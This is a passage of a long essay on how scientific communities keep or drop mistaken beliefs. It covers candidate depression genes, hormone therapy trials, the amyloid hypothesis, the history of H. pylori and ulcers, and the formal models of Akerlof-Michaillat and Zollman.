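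The arrays also allowed genome-wide association studies, which test millions of variants without researchers having to guess in advance which ones matter. These studies require a P value below 0.00000005. In *Depression Gene Risk Doubted* (2009), Risch told UCSF that he found them more reliable than candidate gene studies. He added that the more inputs contribute to a behaviour, the less likely any one of them is to stand out.

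Richard Border and colleagues (2019) used these resources in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* to test the 18 genes most often studied for links to depression. 5-HTTLPR alone featured in 38% of the earlier studies. The arrays could not measure its repeated DNA, so the team inferred each person's version from nearby variants, using two smaller data sets that included both 5-HTTLPR and those variants. They estimated that the inferred versions were right at least 92% of the time.

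The researchers registered their analyses in advance and used samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people. They set a lenient threshold to avoid missing real effects. Only one of the 16 variants they tested passed it. That variant, in the gene COMT, changed the severity of people's current symptoms by less than 2%. For 5-HTTLPR, the lowest P value in eight tests of a direct effect was 0.138. The lowest in 32 tests of an interaction was 0.041, but 32 independent tests would produce one or two values below 0.05 by chance on average. As a set, the 18 genes were no more associated with depression than other genes. One of them, DRD2, showed an association in the consortium's data but not in UK Biobank.

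The same data were good enough to detect known effects. Physical or sexual abuse in childhood multiplied the odds of depression by 1.66. A person's version of 5-HTTLPR changed this effect by a factor of 0.988, which is indistinguishable from no change. Border and colleagues also checked the 16 strongest findings from the consortium's genome-wide study in the UK Biobank sample. Three replicated, which was within the range of two to seven they had expected given the test's low power. Even a large sample can lack the power to replicate tiny effects, but it should have enough to replicate effects as large as those reported in the candidate gene literature.

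### The defenders' reply

Caspi and Moffitt contested the 2009 meta-analysis as soon as it came out, according to Discover's *Scientist Smackdown*, and in 2014 they published a criticism of Culverhouse's protocol as biased. Defenders of the original finding mainly argue that large studies achieve their size by measuring depression and stress badly. UK Biobank participants reported old episodes of depression and old traumas through an online questionnaire. About 59% of them reported a traumatic event in adulthood, which Border and colleagues concede is uncommonly high. Defenders also cite evidence, described in *Interaction between stress and the BDNF Val66Met polymorphism in depression*, that the interaction between genes and stress appears when researchers use interviews or objective records of stress instead of crude questionnaires. They think the interaction is strongest for childhood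 adversity.

Border and colleagues ran a simulation to test how much poor measurement could hide. They replaced half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports with coin tosses, and still had almost 100% power to detect any effect that a study of 1,000 people would have had a 50% chance of finding. A large interaction should therefore have shown up in the big samples despite poor measurement. The earlier studies could not have reliably detected a small one, so their positive results are poor evidence that it exists.

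The interaction might still be large, but only for a kind of stress that the big samples recorded poorly or not at all. In *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk* (2022), a meta-analysis of 22 studies with 27,383 people, the odds ratio was 1.43 for chronic stress and 1.01 for acute stress. If real, this difference would explain some of the earlier disagreement. But it comes from the same kind of small published studies that produced the original problem, and Border and colleagues found nothing for childhood abuse or socioeconomic deprivation, neither of which is brief. A convincing test would need a definition of chronic stress fixed in advance and a large new sample.

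The failure of these particular genes doesn't rule out genetic influence on depression or interactions between genes and circumstances. Keller, the senior author of the 2019 study, said in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019) that depression is heritable, but through "many many variants", each with a minuscule effect.

### A model of how false paradigms persist

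A false paradigm is a mistaken framework that a field keeps using to choose and judge its research. The economist Milton Friedman argued that weak evidence only delays the removal of false theories. Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, built a model in which weak evidence can prevent their removal. In the model, a true paradigm, which describes the world better, competes with a false one, and nobody knows which is which.

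The competition takes place through training and appointments:

1. Established scientists train students. Each student adopts the teacher's paradigm and keeps it for life.
2. Each student applies for a permanent post, and one established scientist, chosen at random, decides.
3. The true paradigm leads to better research on average, but the quality of any one person's work is noisy. Unbiased evaluators would reject holders of the true paradigm with probability α and holders of the false paradigm with the higher probability 1 − β. Akerlof and Michaillat call 1 − β the power of the science.
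4. Evaluators favour their own side by a proportion ε. An evaluator who holds the true paradigm rejects a like-minded candidate with probability (1 − ε)α, and one who holds the false paradigm rejects the same candidate with probability (1 + ε)α. They accept a candidate who holds the false paradigm with probabilities (1 − ε)β and (1 + ε)β respectively.
5. Successful candidates train students of their own, and established scientists retire at a constant rate.

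Let σ be the share of established scientists who hold the true paradigm. The difference between the two groups' chances of appointment is then

J = 1 − (1 + ε)(α + β) + 2ε(α + β)σ

When J is positive, σ rises, and when J is negative, σ falls. The last term makes J depend on σ itself, so the more evaluators one side has, the better its students do. Without bias, J is always positive and the true paradigm wins eventually, as Friedman expected. With bias, it is certain to win from any starting point only if

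1 − β ≥ α + ε/(1 + ε)

Suppose unbiased evaluators would reject 40% of the candidates who hold the true paradigm and 50% of those who hold the false one, and that ε is 0.25. The right-hand side is 0.4 + 0.2, so the field needs a power of 60% and has only 50%. The outcome then depends on how many evaluators hold the true paradigm at the start. If 20% do, a candidate who holds it has a 20% chance of meeting an evaluator who shares it, and a 54% chance of a post (0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50%). A candidate who holds the false paradigm has a 57.5% chance (0.2 × 37.5% + 0.8 × 62.5%). The false paradigm therefore spreads even though its holders do worse research.

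| Evaluators who hold the true paradigm | Power | Chance of a post, true paradigm | Chance of a post, false paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 54% | 57.5% |
| 40% | 50% | 58% | 52.5% |
| 20% | 65% | 54% | 40% |

With 50% power, the tipping point comes when about 28% of evaluators hold the true paradigm. A field that starts below that share can still recover if its tests improve, but the longer that takes, the more power they need. When the share is 20%, a power of 53% is enough to reverse the trend. As the share approaches zero, the required power rises to 60%.

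Akerlof and Michaillat cite some evidence for the bias, including research showing that academics favour their own school of thought in hiring, conference invitations, peer review and grants. In an experiment by the psychologist Henri Tajfel, telling boys whether they preferred the paintings of Klee or Kandinsky was enough to make them favour their own group.

Power in the model also depends on whether evaluators use the evidence they have. In 1961 the surgeon George Crile published figures showing that removing the whole breast and the surrounding muscle saved no more cancer patients than much less invasive operations. In 1968 surgeons still used the radical operation in 86% of breast cancer surgeries. A randomised trial did not confirm his finding until 1981. Trainees qualified by performing the standard operation well, so Crile's data had no effect on who became a surgeon.

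### How well the model fits the depression studies

Much of the case matches the model. Tests of candidate genes had very low power, and many researchers kept studying the genes after the negative meta-analysis of 2009. Border and colleagues found that interest had not declined over the 25 years of publications they examined. The strongest evidence against the candidate genes came from far more powerful tests, with samples more than a hundred times as large as the typical earlier one. But the match is loose, because nobody has measured how much psychiatric researchers favoured people or papers from their own side, and low power and selective publication might have sustained the literature without favouritism.

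The model's scientists never change their minds, but at least some real ones were willing to risk having to change theirs. Margit Burmeister co-wrote the 2011 meta-analysis that supported the interaction. Two years later she co-wrote Culverhouse's protocol with Marcus Munafò, who had found no interaction in a smaller meta-analysis. People who had reached opposite conclusions agreed on a test before seeing its result. This shows that insiders contributed to the correction, but not how many of them changed their beliefs afterwards.

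The main pressure came from researchers with other methods. Merikangas's remark suggests that geneticists didn't need persuading, and their arrays and consortia made the decisive samples possible. The geneticists were also a partly separate community, whereas the model has a single pool of evaluators. If each side in the worked example appointed only its own students, as departments in different disciplines largely do, the true paradigm's holders would appoint 70% of their students and the false paradigm's holders 62.5%. The true paradigm would therefore gain share even from a tiny start. With these numbers, a separate community protects a good idea that a single biased field would eliminate. A population of AI researchers that all ran on one AI model would have no such community unless its operators created one.

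Funding also played a part, but its effect is harder to measure. Funders paid for UK Biobank and similar resources for many purposes besides this dispute. A National Institute of Mental Health working group had already recommended moving away from candidate genes when Border and colleagues urged depression researchers to abandon them. Finding out whether grants shifted before or after researchers' opinions did would require counting funded projects over time.

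Researchers still use the older candidate-gene approach. *A Systematic Review of Candidate Genes for Major Depression* (Norkeviciene, Gocentiene and colleagues, 2022) covers studies published between 2012 and 2019. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, covers reports that single genes change how exercise affects depression, but warns that large and reliable effects of this kind are statistically unlikely.

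## Hormone therapy and amyloid, where decisive trials were expensive

Cheap genotyping eventually gave depression researchers the samples they needed. No similar shortcut exists for finding out whether a pill prevents heart attacks or an infusion slows dementia. Researchers have to treat thousands of people, give thousands more a placebo, and wait years to see who gets worse. Testing two medical beliefs required trials of this kind. Doctors prescribed hormones after menopause partly to protect women's hearts, until large trials found no protection. Researchers have tested the amyloid hypothesis, the idea that a build-up of the protein fragment amyloid-beta drives Alzheimer's disease, in many more trials and still disagree about it.

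### Why doctors thought hormones protected the heart

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Premarin, an estrogen pill, for hot flashes in 1942, according to Shaw Local's *FDA removes menopause hormone therapy warning after 20 years* (2026). By the 1990s millions of American women took estrogen, alone or with a progestin, a hormone that protects the lining of the womb from cancer. Many expected the pills to also reduce heart disease and dementia, according to Castanet's *FDA will remove long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs*.

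This expectation came from observational studies, which compared women who had chosen to take hormones with women who had not. In the studies cited by Hulley, Grady and colleagues in *Randomized Trial of Estrogen Plus Progestin for Secondary Prevention*, hormone users who already had coronary disease had 35% to 80% fewer further events, such as heart attacks, than non-users. *Hormone Replacement*, a commentary for doctors, describes the conventional view that hormones roughly halve coronary disease. Vickers, Martin and Meade (2007), in *The Women's international study of long-duration oestrogen after menopause (WISDOM)*, recall that they had no randomised evidence on long-term use when they designed their British trial, although several studies had found lower death rates among users.

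But women who choose hormones may be healthier to begin with. Suppose hormones do nothing for the heart, and that over some period 1% of health-conscious women have a coronary event, compared with 3% of other women. If 70% of hormone users are health-conscious but only 30% of non-users are, 1,000 users will have 16 events and 1,000 non-users will have 24. Hormones will seem to cut the risk by a third. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as smoking, but not for the rest. Studies of this kind therefore have correlated errors, and each new one can make the belief look better supported.

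### HERS and the Women's Health Initiative

A randomised trial removes this problem because chance decides who gets the drug. In the Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study (HERS), Hulley and colleagues enrolled 2,763 women with coronary disease, whose average age was 67. About half took a daily pill of estrogen and progestin, and the rest took an identical-looking placebo. Finding the participants took 68,561 screening interviews, about 25 for each woman enrolled. The pill's manufacturer, Wyeth-Ayerst, paid $40 million for the trial, according to *The Heart and Estrogen/Progestin Replacement Study (HERS)* (1998).

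After an average of 4.1 years, 172 women in the hormone group and 176 in the placebo group had suffered a heart attack or died of coronary disease. The ratio of the two rates was 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.22), so the trial rules out a halving of the rate. Dangerous blood clots in the veins were nearly three times as common with hormones (34 cases against 12). The pills improved the women's cholesterol, so anyone judging the treatment by cholesterol alone would have expected it to work.

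The data also offered a possible reason to discount the result. The hormone group had 52% more coronary events than the placebo group in the first year, but 33% fewer in the fourth and fifth. Hulley and colleagues advised women with coronary disease not to start the treatment to protect their hearts, but thought those already taking it could reasonably continue. Because of the late trend, the investigators kept following the women, and *Cardiovascular disease outcomes during 6.8 years of hormone therapy* reports that the late advantage did not last.

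HERS could not show whether hormones protected healthy women, because it enrolled women with heart disease. The investigators chose them because they have more heart attacks, which allows a smaller trial. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 420 coronary events for an 80% chance of detecting a 24% reduction, the effect HERS was planned to detect. At the HERS rate of 3.3% a year, that takes roughly 13,000 woman-years of observation. Healthy women have about a tenth as many events, so the same test takes about 130,000 woman-years.

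The Women's Health Initiative (WHI), which the US government funded, was large enough. Its main report, *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002), describes 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 who took the same pill as in HERS or a placebo. The researchers planned to follow them for 8.5 years, or about 141,000 woman-years. The trial's safety board recommended stopping after an average follow-up of 5.2 years, because breast cancers had passed a limit set in advance and the overall harms exceeded the benefits.

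| Outcome | Rate with hormones divided by rate with placebo | Difference per 10,000 women per year |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 1.29 | 7 more |
| Stroke | 1.41 | 8 more |
| Blood clot in the lung | 2.13 | 8 more |
| Invasive breast cancer | 1.26 | 8 more |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.63 | 6 fewer |
| Hip fracture | 0.66 | 5 fewer |

When the main harms and benefits are counted together, hormones caused 19 extra serious events per 10,000 women per year, or about one for every 100 women over the length of the trial. Deaths were about equal in the two groups.

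A parallel WHI trial gave estrogen alone to women who had had hysterectomies. The US National Institutes of Health stopped it after 6.8 years because estrogen had increased strokes without protecting the heart, according to *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials*. But *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* reports that in the long run these women had about 21% fewer invasive breast cancers than the placebo group. So the harms found for one hormone treatment did not all apply to another.

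HERS cost about $14,500 per participant. At that price, the 16,608-woman WHI trial would have cost about $240 million, and both WHI hormone trials together nearly $400 million. These are rough estimates, since the WHI may have spent more or less per woman.

### A correction applied too broadly

Castanet reports that hormone therapy prescriptions fell sharply after 2002 among women of all ages, including those in early menopause. In 2003 the FDA added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, and the warning came to cover all estrogen drugs. One obstetrician told Shaw Local that doctors became "nervous" about prescribing any of them to anyone.

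This reaction went well beyond the evidence. The WHI tested whether hormones prevented chronic disease. Its participants averaged 63 years old, most had passed menopause more than ten years earlier, and they did not have hot flashes, according to *Cardiovascular Risk Associated with Menopause and Menopause Hormone Therapy*. The WHI tested only pills, but the warning also covered skin patches and vaginal creams. The trial did not study whether a woman of 51 should take hormones to relieve hot flashes.

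Later subgroup analyses suggested that the added heart risk fell mainly on older women, and researchers proposed a "timing hypothesis", that hormones are safer, and perhaps beneficial, when women start them near menopause. The hypothesis is plausible, but researchers formed it after seeing the results. The main WHI trial recorded only 286 coronary cases across all ages, and younger women have few heart attacks, so the trial provided little evidence about the women who matter most for the hypothesis.

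In November 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove most of the boxed warning. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, argued that hormone therapy carries few risks for women who start before 60 or within ten years of menopause. He also suggested that only antibiotics and vaccines might do more for older women's health. Other experts, some of whom had worked on the original research, disputed the broad health claims. Critics also objected that the agency had not asked its independent advisers to consider the change in public.

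The revised labels are less sweeping than Makary's claims. FDA (2026) announced the first six in February. They drop the statements on cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the boxed warning, but the heart and breast cancer warnings remain elsewhere on the label. Estrogen-only products that act on the whole body also keep a boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining. By October the agency had approved new labels for three more patches.

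The agency has a good case that the old warning discouraged women who could have benefited. In 2020 only about 2 million American women aged 46 to 65 received a hormone prescription, out of roughly 41 million in a similar age range. But the belief that hormones prevent disease in women of 50 needs better evidence than the belief that they relieve hot flashes. Few women have heart attacks at that age, so a decisive test would have to follow very large numbers of them for a long time and would probably cost more than the WHI.

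### The amyloid hypothesis and its failed trials

Amyloid-beta forms clumps, called plaques, in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The strongest evidence that it is a cause comes from rare inherited mutations that change how the body makes amyloid and bring on the disease early in life. The hypothesis never depended on any single laboratory result, including the retracted 2006 paper by Sylvain Lesné and colleagues. If the hypothesis is correct, removing amyloid should slow the disease, which doctors can test.

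Drug companies tested this with antibodies that bind to amyloid. Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026) counts 17 large trials of seven antibodies. Twelve of the trials tested drugs that missed their main goals, and three tested aducanumab, which failed one of its two pivotal trials and later left the market.

Supporters of the hypothesis had explanations for these failures:

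- **Patient choice.** The researcher Jeffrey Cummings says that 20% to 30% of people entering past trials turned out to have no amyloid in their brains, according to City News Service's *Alzheimer's Breaks Through. Parkinson's Plays Catch-Up*. An anti-amyloid drug could not have helped them.
- **Dose.** Aducanumab's maker, Biogen, argued that too few people in the failed trial had received the highest dose for long enough. More generally, several of the failed antibodies removed little amyloid.
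- **Timing.** The disease can begin in the brain about 15 years before symptoms, so a drug given after memory loss may come too late.

Each explanation could be right, and researchers acted on some of them. They now use amyloid scans to exclude people without amyloid from trials. They also tested the timing explanation by giving the antibody solanezumab to people who had amyloid but no symptoms. The drug failed, as BioSpace's *Lilly's Alzheimer's Struggles Continue as Preclinical Disease Asset Fails Phase III* reported. But solanezumab clears little plaque, so supporters could still say that nobody had tested strong removal early enough.

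### How much a failed trial should count

A trial always tests a hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions, such as that the dose is high enough, the patients are suitable and the treatment comes early enough. When the trial fails, the hypothesis or any of these assumptions may be wrong. Bayes' rule shows how far the failure should lower confidence in the hypothesis.

Suppose researchers are 80% sure of the hypothesis. If it is true and the auxiliary assumptions hold, the trial has a 90% chance of success. Otherwise it has a 5% chance of succeeding by luck. If the researchers are 95% sure of the auxiliary assumptions, a failed trial should lower their confidence in the hypothesis from 80% to about 38%. If they are only 50% sure of those assumptions, it should lower their confidence only to about 69%. An expensive trial therefore settles little when its auxiliary assumptions are doubtful,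 even if it has high statistical power.

Repeated failures add much evidence against a hypothesis only if the trials could have failed for different reasons. If each trial's auxiliary assumptions have a 50% chance of holding and faults are independent, confidence in the hypothesis would be about 55% after two failures, 40% after three and 27% after four. But if a single shared fault, such as treating everyone too late, could explain every failure, confidence would still be 67% after four, barely lower than after one. Supporters of the amyloid hypothesis were therefore not necessarily irrational to keep believing it through a dozen failures, but testing it required a trial without the suspected fault.

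An auxiliary explanation becomes an evasion when nobody tests it, or when a new one replaces it after each failure. Its proponents can avoid both by saying beforehand what result would make them give it up. HERS is a good example, because the investigators followed the women for longer and found that the late benefit disappeared.

The same habit appears in research on tau, another protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease and now a leading alternative target. Biogen's drug diranersen, which reduces tau, missed its main goal in a mid-sized trial, and higher doses did not work better. But the 60 patients on the lowest dose declined 38% more slowly over two years than the comparison group, according to BioSpace's *CTAD 2026* (2026). That difference was not statistically significant. Biogen is taking the lowest dose into a larger trial, which could vindicate that choice or show that the earlier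 result was due to chance.

### Lecanemab and donanemab

Two antibodies that clear plaque well have now succeeded in large trials of people with early symptoms. In an 18-month trial of 1,795 people, those who took lecanemab declined by 0.45 points less on an 18-point dementia scale than those who took a placebo, a 27% reduction. In a 76-week trial of 1,736 people, donanemab reduced the decline by about 0.7 points, or 29%.

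The same results can sound large or small depending on how they are described. If decline is steady, patients on lecanemab took 18 months to decline as far as untreated patients would have in about 13. But the 0.45-point difference is only 2.5% of the scale. Robert Howard, a psychiatrist at University College London, told Applied Clinical Trials that such benefits fall below accepted levels of clinical effectiveness and reached statistical significance only because the trials were very large.

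The sceptics' strongest recent evidence is a review by Francesco Nonino and colleagues for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2026) pools the 17 trials, with 20,342 participants. The average benefit was 0.11 standard deviations on a test of thinking and memory and 0.12 on the dementia scale. For every 1,000 people treated, about 107 more had brain swelling visible on scans, though most had no symptoms from it. The reviewers worried that side effects let some participants guess they were on the drug, which could have influenced their scores. They concluded that removing amyloid does not seem to bring meaningful benefit and that research should turn to other mechanisms.

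Critics object to the pooling because 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that doctors no longer use, and averaging them with the two approved drugs was bound to give a weak result. Bart De Strooper, who studies dementia at University College London, said that the review "turns therapeutic progress into statistical noise". The objection is fair for a patient deciding whether to take lecanemab. It is also fair as a point about the amyloid hypothesis, which does not predict that a drug will work if it leaves amyloid in place. But the critics still have to explain why the two drugs that remove amyloid well help so little.

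Supporters' best argument is that the drugs work better when given early. Eli Lilly, which makes donanemab, reported in 2023 that people at the earliest stage of disease had 60% slower decline, though this was a company's analysis of a subgroup. Supporters can also cite longer studies. After five years, 61.9% of patients who had stayed on lecanemab had moved to a worse stage of the disease, compared with 77.5% of untreated people, according to Inc. Russia (2026). But the untreated people came from an outside database, because the trial's placebo group did not stay on placebo. Patients who stay on a drug for five years may be healthier than others, and the same problem misled doctors about hormones. Donanemab's three-year extension study also used an outside comparison, although it included people randomly assigned in the original trial to start the drug late.

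Randomised trials in people without symptoms should test the timing explanation much better. *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (Redacción Médica, 2026) describes one such trial, of donanemab, as under way in September 2026. In November, Genentech (2026) said that its trial of another plaque-clearing antibody, trontinemab, had begun enrolling. If these drugs clear plaque for years before symptoms and people still decline at the usual rate, supporters will have few auxiliary assumptions left to blame. If decline slows substantially, sceptics will have to accept that the earlier trials treated people too late.

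Drug developers are testing other approaches while the amyloid question remains open. Nearly 75% of the 158 Alzheimer's drugs in clinical trials have targets other than amyloid and tau, according to ADDF's *New Diranersen Data at CTAD Mark Continued Progress Toward Combination Therapies* (2026). This variety protects the field if the amyloid hypothesis turns out to be wrong or incomplete.

### Why a costly test comes late

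A research community can have good reasons to postpone an expensive test. The money might answer several cheaper questions instead, and better tools may make a later test more informative, as amyloid scans did. A simple calculation shows when a test is worth its price:

serious events avoided = *p* × *N* × *h* × *T*

Here *p* is the probability that the belief is wrong, *N* is the number of people acting on it, *h* is the harm each of them suffers per year if it is wrong, and *T* is the number of years for which the result would change what they do.

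Suppose a million women take the combined pill, it causes 19 extra events per 10,000 women per year, as in the WHI, and a trial's result would change practice for ten years. If there is a 10% chance that the belief is wrong, a trial would prevent 1,900 events on average. At $240 million, that is about $126,000 per event. But the same biased observational studies that produced the belief may also persuade everyone that the chance is only 1%. The expected cost would then be about $1.26 million per event, and a funder could reasonably spend the money elsewhere.

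As more people act on the belief, the price per event falls and the case for testing grows stronger, but a trial also becomes harder to run. Doctors who are sure that a treatment works may think it wrong to give anyone a placebo, and patients may refuse to take one. By the end of HERS, its safety board doubted that enough women would agree to continue without knowing which pill they were taking. The organisation that pays for a trial also may not benefit from the result. If a drug proves harmful, women and their insurers benefit from finding out, but its manufacturer loses sales.

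More researchers would not have made the wait for decisive trial results much shorter. A thousand AI agents could reanalyse every observational study of hormones in a few days and reproduce the same bias in most of them, but a trial would still have to run until enough women had heart attacks. Some tests in alignment research are also difficult because running them could do harm.

The wait for the WHI's results harmed some women who were already taking hormones. A million women taking the combined pill for the ten years before the WHI reported would have suffered about 19,000 extra serious events if they had faced the same risk as its participants. Many real users were younger than the participants, so the true number per woman may have been lower. Alzheimer's doctors now face a similar choice about treating people who have amyloid but no symptoms. Reuben (2026), in *Preclinical Alzheimer's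 Disease*, part of a series sponsored by Eli Lilly, compares early treatment to controlling cholesterol to prevent heart attacks, but considers it premature to screen people without symptoms because the treatment is unproven. In HERS, hormone pills also improved cholesterol but did not prevent heart attacks.

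## Stomach ulcers and the cost of agreeing too early

The trials that settled the hormone question took thousands of women and many years. The trial that did most to change doctors' minds about the cause of stomach ulcers began in 1985, enrolled only 100 patients and examined them after ten weeks. Doctors could have run a similar trial decades earlier, but few thought the idea behind it was worth testing.

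Peptic ulcers are open sores in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. Their major cause is a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, which antibiotics can kill. For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed ulcers mainly on stomach acid.

### How doctors lost interest in bacteria

Two bacteriologists proposed a bacterial cause for stomach ulcers in 1875, and several researchers saw spiral bacteria in stomachs before 1900. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist E. D. Palmer reported on tissue samples from 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy. He found no bacteria living in the stomach lining and concluded that earlier researchers had seen contamination. But his staining method was unsuitable for spiral bacteria, which show up much better with a silver stain. Two researchers had already warned about this in a paper that Palmer cited.

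In the usual account, Palmer's large, careful study persuaded gastroenterologists to drop the bacterial explanation, and research on it stopped for about twenty years. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked this account against 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the years just before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed them in any detail, while 145 mentioned acid. The search covered only one database and one language, and it can't show when researchers lost interest. But it is good evidence that few researchers still supported the bacterial explanation when Palmer published his study.

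The idea that bacteria cause ulcers already had a poor reputation. Edward Rosenow, an influential supporter, thought that bacteria spread to the stomach from infected teeth and tonsils, and he advised surgeons to remove the sources of infection. Other researchers could not reproduce his results. Meanwhile, surgeons were treating ulcers successfully by cutting the vagus nerve, which controls acid secretion. Ulcers also became much more common among soldiers in the Second World War, and many doctors concluded that stress caused them.

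A few people kept working on bacteria. In Science-Based Medicine, the physician Kimball Atwood tells the story of John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in Greece who devised an antibiotic treatment in 1958 and eventually claimed nearly perfect results in 30,000 patients. In 1966 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper. The next year he asked the Greek health minister for a trial comparing his pills in 50 patients with the usual treatment in 50 others. He wrote that he could understand why officials would not approve his treatment, but not "their refusal to test it". The officials turned him down, and in 1968 a disciplinary committee fined him. His surviving notes don't record how each patient fared, so nobody can now tell how well the pills worked.

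### Marshall and Warren

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in tissue from patients with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. He used a silver stain to see them clearly. Barry Marshall, a trainee doctor, joined him in 1981, and in 1982 they collected samples from 100 patients. Thagard (1997) reports in *Ulcers and Bacteria II* that separate departments recorded symptoms, examinations and laboratory results, and nobody saw a patient's complete results until the statistician had all the data. All 13 patients with a duodenal ulcer had the bacteria.

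They also needed to grow the organism, and they succeeded partly by luck. Laboratory staff discarded the first 34 cultures when nothing had grown within 48 hours. The 35th sat undisturbed over a five-day Easter holiday, and tiny colonies appeared.

The 1982 study could not show that the bacteria caused ulcers, since ulcers might make it easier for bacteria to settle. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria to test whether they cause disease. He developed gastritis and took an antibiotic before any ulcer could form, so his experiment supported a bacterial cause only for gastritis. The title of Weintraub (2010), *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*, is therefore wrong about the ulcer.

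The 1985 trial tested the claim about ulcers in 100 patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and the infection. Each took either cimetidine, which suppresses acid, or bismuth, an old remedy that also acts against bacteria, along with either the antibiotic tinidazole or a placebo. Bismuth with tinidazole cleared the infection most often, in 20 of 27 patients. After ten weeks, ulcers had healed in 92% of the patients with no detectable bacteria, but in only 61% of those who were still infected. Patients were randomly assigned to drugs, but not to having their infection cleared, so other differences between them may account for some of that gap. Many other groups then ran similar trials and found that antibiotics heal ulcers and prevent them from returning.

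### Whether acceptance was slow

Popular accounts present Marshall as a lone doctor fighting a closed profession, and some gastroenterologists did resist him. In 1983 the Australian gastroenterologists' society rejected a paper he had submitted to its meeting. Walter Peterson, one of the sceptics, told Good Morning America that Marshall called him and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia" and "came across as a zealot".

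The sceptics also had good scientific reasons for doubt. Thagard describes the evidence in the mid-1980s as meagre, and reports that even gastroenterologists interested in the idea disliked hearing it promoted before anyone had tested it carefully. By the 1990s researchers had done careful experiments, and speakers at conferences had moved on to how the bacteria cause ulcers and how to get rid of them. In 1994, ten years after Marshall and Warren's main paper in *The Lancet* and six years after the published trial, a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. The field changed its mind quickly compared with research on depression genes or the amyloid hypothesis. Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005 (Scientific American, *Medicine and Physiology Nobel Awarded to H. pylori Researchers*).

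Microbiologists welcomed the new idea before gastroenterologists did, and some began finding the bacteria in their own patients. This made gastroenterologists take the idea more seriously. Geneticists had a similar influence on depression research. Both groups came from neighbouring disciplines, had no commitment to the accepted explanation, and had better tools for testing it.

Atwood extends the defence to the decades before Marshall and Warren. He argues that doctors lacked the tools to find the cause, because a safe and simple way to sample the stomachs of living patients became widely available only in the late 1970s, and nobody had grown any related bacterium until 1968. Acid treatment also healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% on a placebo, although the ulcers usually came back when treatment stopped. He adds that doctors have good reason to distrust treatments for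 an infection that nobody has identified. Early in the twentieth century, for example, some psychiatrists blamed insanity on bacteria and had patients' teeth and colons removed.

Nobody identified the bacterium because they lacked the tools, but Lykoudis's proposed trial didn't require identifying it. Doctors could already see ulcers on X-rays, and comparing 50 patients with 50 others would probably have revealed an effect as large as the one Marshall later found. The harmful delay came before 1979, while almost nobody was collecting the evidence that could have changed doctors' minds.

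### Zollman's model

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher of science Kevin Zollman modeled how a community of sensible researchers can stop testing the better of two options. He adapted the model from work by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Such models are called bandit problems, after the "one-armed bandit" (a slot machine), because a gambler can learn how often a machine pays out only by playing it.

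The model works as follows:

1. An old treatment succeeds half the time, and everyone knows this. A new treatment succeeds with probability 0.5 + ε. The researchers know only that its rate is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε.
2. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better.
3. In each round, every researcher gives *n* patients whichever treatment she thinks is better. Anyone who uses the old treatment learns nothing about the new one.
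4. Each researcher sees her own results and those of her neighbours in a communication network, then revises her belief by Bayes' rule.
5. The process ends when everyone uses the old treatment, since no new evidence can then arrive, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

If the new treatment succeeds in *k* of *n* patients, the researchers who see that result multiply their odds that it is better by

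((0.5 + ε) ÷ (0.5 − ε))^(2*k* − *n*)

The odds therefore rise when more than half the patients recover and fall when fewer than half do. In Zollman's simulations, ε was 0.001 and each researcher treated 1,000 patients per round. With a difference this small, a better treatment will cure fewer than half the patients in about 46% of rounds, so researchers need many rounds to tell the treatments apart.

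### One unlucky round

Zollman illustrates the danger with four researchers, A, B, C and D, who assign probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 to the new treatment being better. Only C and D think it is probably better, so only they test it. It is better, but both get mildly disappointing results. Each result had a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so each multiplies the odds that it is better by two-thirds.

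If all four see both results, everyone's belief falls below 0.5. The community then permanently stops testing the new treatment, even though nobody reasoned badly. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

Now suppose the researchers are in a line, in the order C, A, B, D, and each hears only from their neighbors, so D never learns of C's result.

| Researcher | Belief at the start | After the round, if everyone shares | After the round, in a line |
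|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

In the line, D still thinks the new treatment is probably better and tests it again. There is a 36% chance that her next two results are favourable, in which case B's belief rises to 0.59 and B starts testing it too. B's results then reach A. Even if D relied on her own results alone, a standard formula for random walks gives her a one in three chance of never giving up. If everyone shares results, the new treatment has no chance after the same unlucky start.

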